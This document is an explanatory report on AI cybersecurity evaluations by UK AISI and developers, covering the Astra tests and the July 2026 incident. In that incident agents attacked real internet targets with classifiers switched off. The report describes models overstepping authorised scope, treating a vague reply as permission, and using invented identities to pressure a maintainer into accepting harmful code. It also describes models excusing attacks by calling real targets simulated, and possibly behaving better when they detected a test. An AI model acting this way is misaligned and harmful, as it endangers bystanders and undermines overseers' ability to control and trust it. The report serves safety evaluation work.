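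UK AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous activity. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's post on preparing Astra for release, describes them as one layer of protection, alongside refusals trained into the model and later detection of misuse. Switching off the classifiers leaves the trained refusals in place, so the test can show what the model does when no classifier blocks it. This is useful because an attacker might get round the classifiers and some trusted users may work without them. With the classifiers on, a low rate of attacks could mean either that the model rarely attempts them or that the classifiers block most of its attempts.

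But the test cannot measure how often a member of the public would see such an attack, or how well the classifiers work. The 29.2% rate would fall to about 0.3% if the classifiers stopped 99 of every 100 attacks, but it would hardly fall if they failed on the same unusual cases in which the model misbehaves. Only a second test with the classifiers on could show which is true.

The instructions mattered too. UK AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside that scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. This vague reply tested what the model does without a clear answer, which is perhaps more common in an office than a refusal. Testing whether it obeys a refusal would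 have required a stricter reply, such as a plain "no".

OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from its own tests. It reports in Astra's system card that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These results need not conflict with UK AISI's, because OpenAI's simulation sampled its staff's usual work, while UK AISI set up situations similar to earlier incidents. A model can misbehave less often in ordinary work and more often in a rare, difficult situation. OpenAI's figures are therefore more useful to a company that wants a coding assistant, and UK AISI's to a security team planning for the worst.

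### When a model treats its targets as simulated

UK AISI considered awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its Astra results. The signs that reveal a simulation are hard to remove. Earlier, in April 2026, the institute placed an open-source agent in a closed test environment on its own research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

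Researchers at UK AISI found a reason to keep some runs in which a model writes that it is probably in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated a hacking test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. All of the model's mistakes about its targets were in treating real ones as simulated.

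Remarks about a simulation may therefore be excuses for an attack rather than its cause. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 30 contain an attack. In 25 of those 30, and in 10 of the 70 harmless runs, the model writes that its targets are simulated. Discarding all 35 of these runs leaves 5 attacks in 65 runs, which lowers the attack rate from 30% to about 8%. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

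That advice does not cover models that behave well because they have recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models did better in these recreations because of improved training or because they noticed that they were being evaluated. Evaluators could investigate this by varying how realistic the simulation is. If good behaviour becomes rarer as the signs of a test disappear, awareness of the test probably explains part of it. Records of the models' conduct in real work would be better evidence, but developers hold most of those.

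The journalist Sweta Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic recreated the incident by restarting the original test from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 went on to attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This is strong evidence that the models differ in that situation, but the 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions of any kind in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs of the original test, or 21%.

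### Tests that reached real people

UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives the institute's first account of that test. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to press one of its maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

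UK AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a closed environment. The access was meant to let them download tools, as a human attacker would. UK AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the agents' full ability. Both choices were common in such tests. The programmer Simon Willison argued on his blog that this combination made attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". UK AISI says it did not anticipate the attacks, but concedes that it was too slow to reconsider open access as models improved.

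The instructions were also open to misunderstanding. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. UK AISI adds that they did not forbid the agents to use the open internet for attacks or to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. The mistake does not fully explain what happened, because agents also overstepped the limits in runs with correct instructions.

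Containment is partly a matter of internal validity, as well as safety. A test can harm a bystander and still measure a model's ability accurately, but in July the lack of containment also damaged the measurement. One agent left messages and account details online that later agents found and used. The runs were no longer independent, so an ordinary interval for 9 out of 43 (11% to 35%) is too narrow to rely on. An agent that gets help from outside the simulation is also not doing the task the evaluator intended.

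Testing without internet access reduces external validity, since real attackers have it. Evaluators should address this by copying useful websites into the simulation, or by allowing a few approved ones as CAISI does, rather than by exposing strangers to an experiment they never agreed to. If an evaluator cannot measure an ability without that exposure, it should leave the ability unmeasured and say so. None of the Network's eight principles of February 2026 mentions containment, although other testers have had the same problem. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes similar disclosures by two testing organisations on a single day in August.

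UK AISI now requires a reason for each decision to grant internet access, and it has been building monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. In July, its general security monitoring had raised an alert on the fourth day. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute also checks that the intended route through a task works, and has searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and remaining work. Three weeks later, UK AISI (2026) stated in its post on the causes of the incident that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

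The Zero Energy tests, published in December, took place entirely offline. A fault in the network gave the models a better starting point than intended, which could have distorted the result, but the models could not reach anyone outside.
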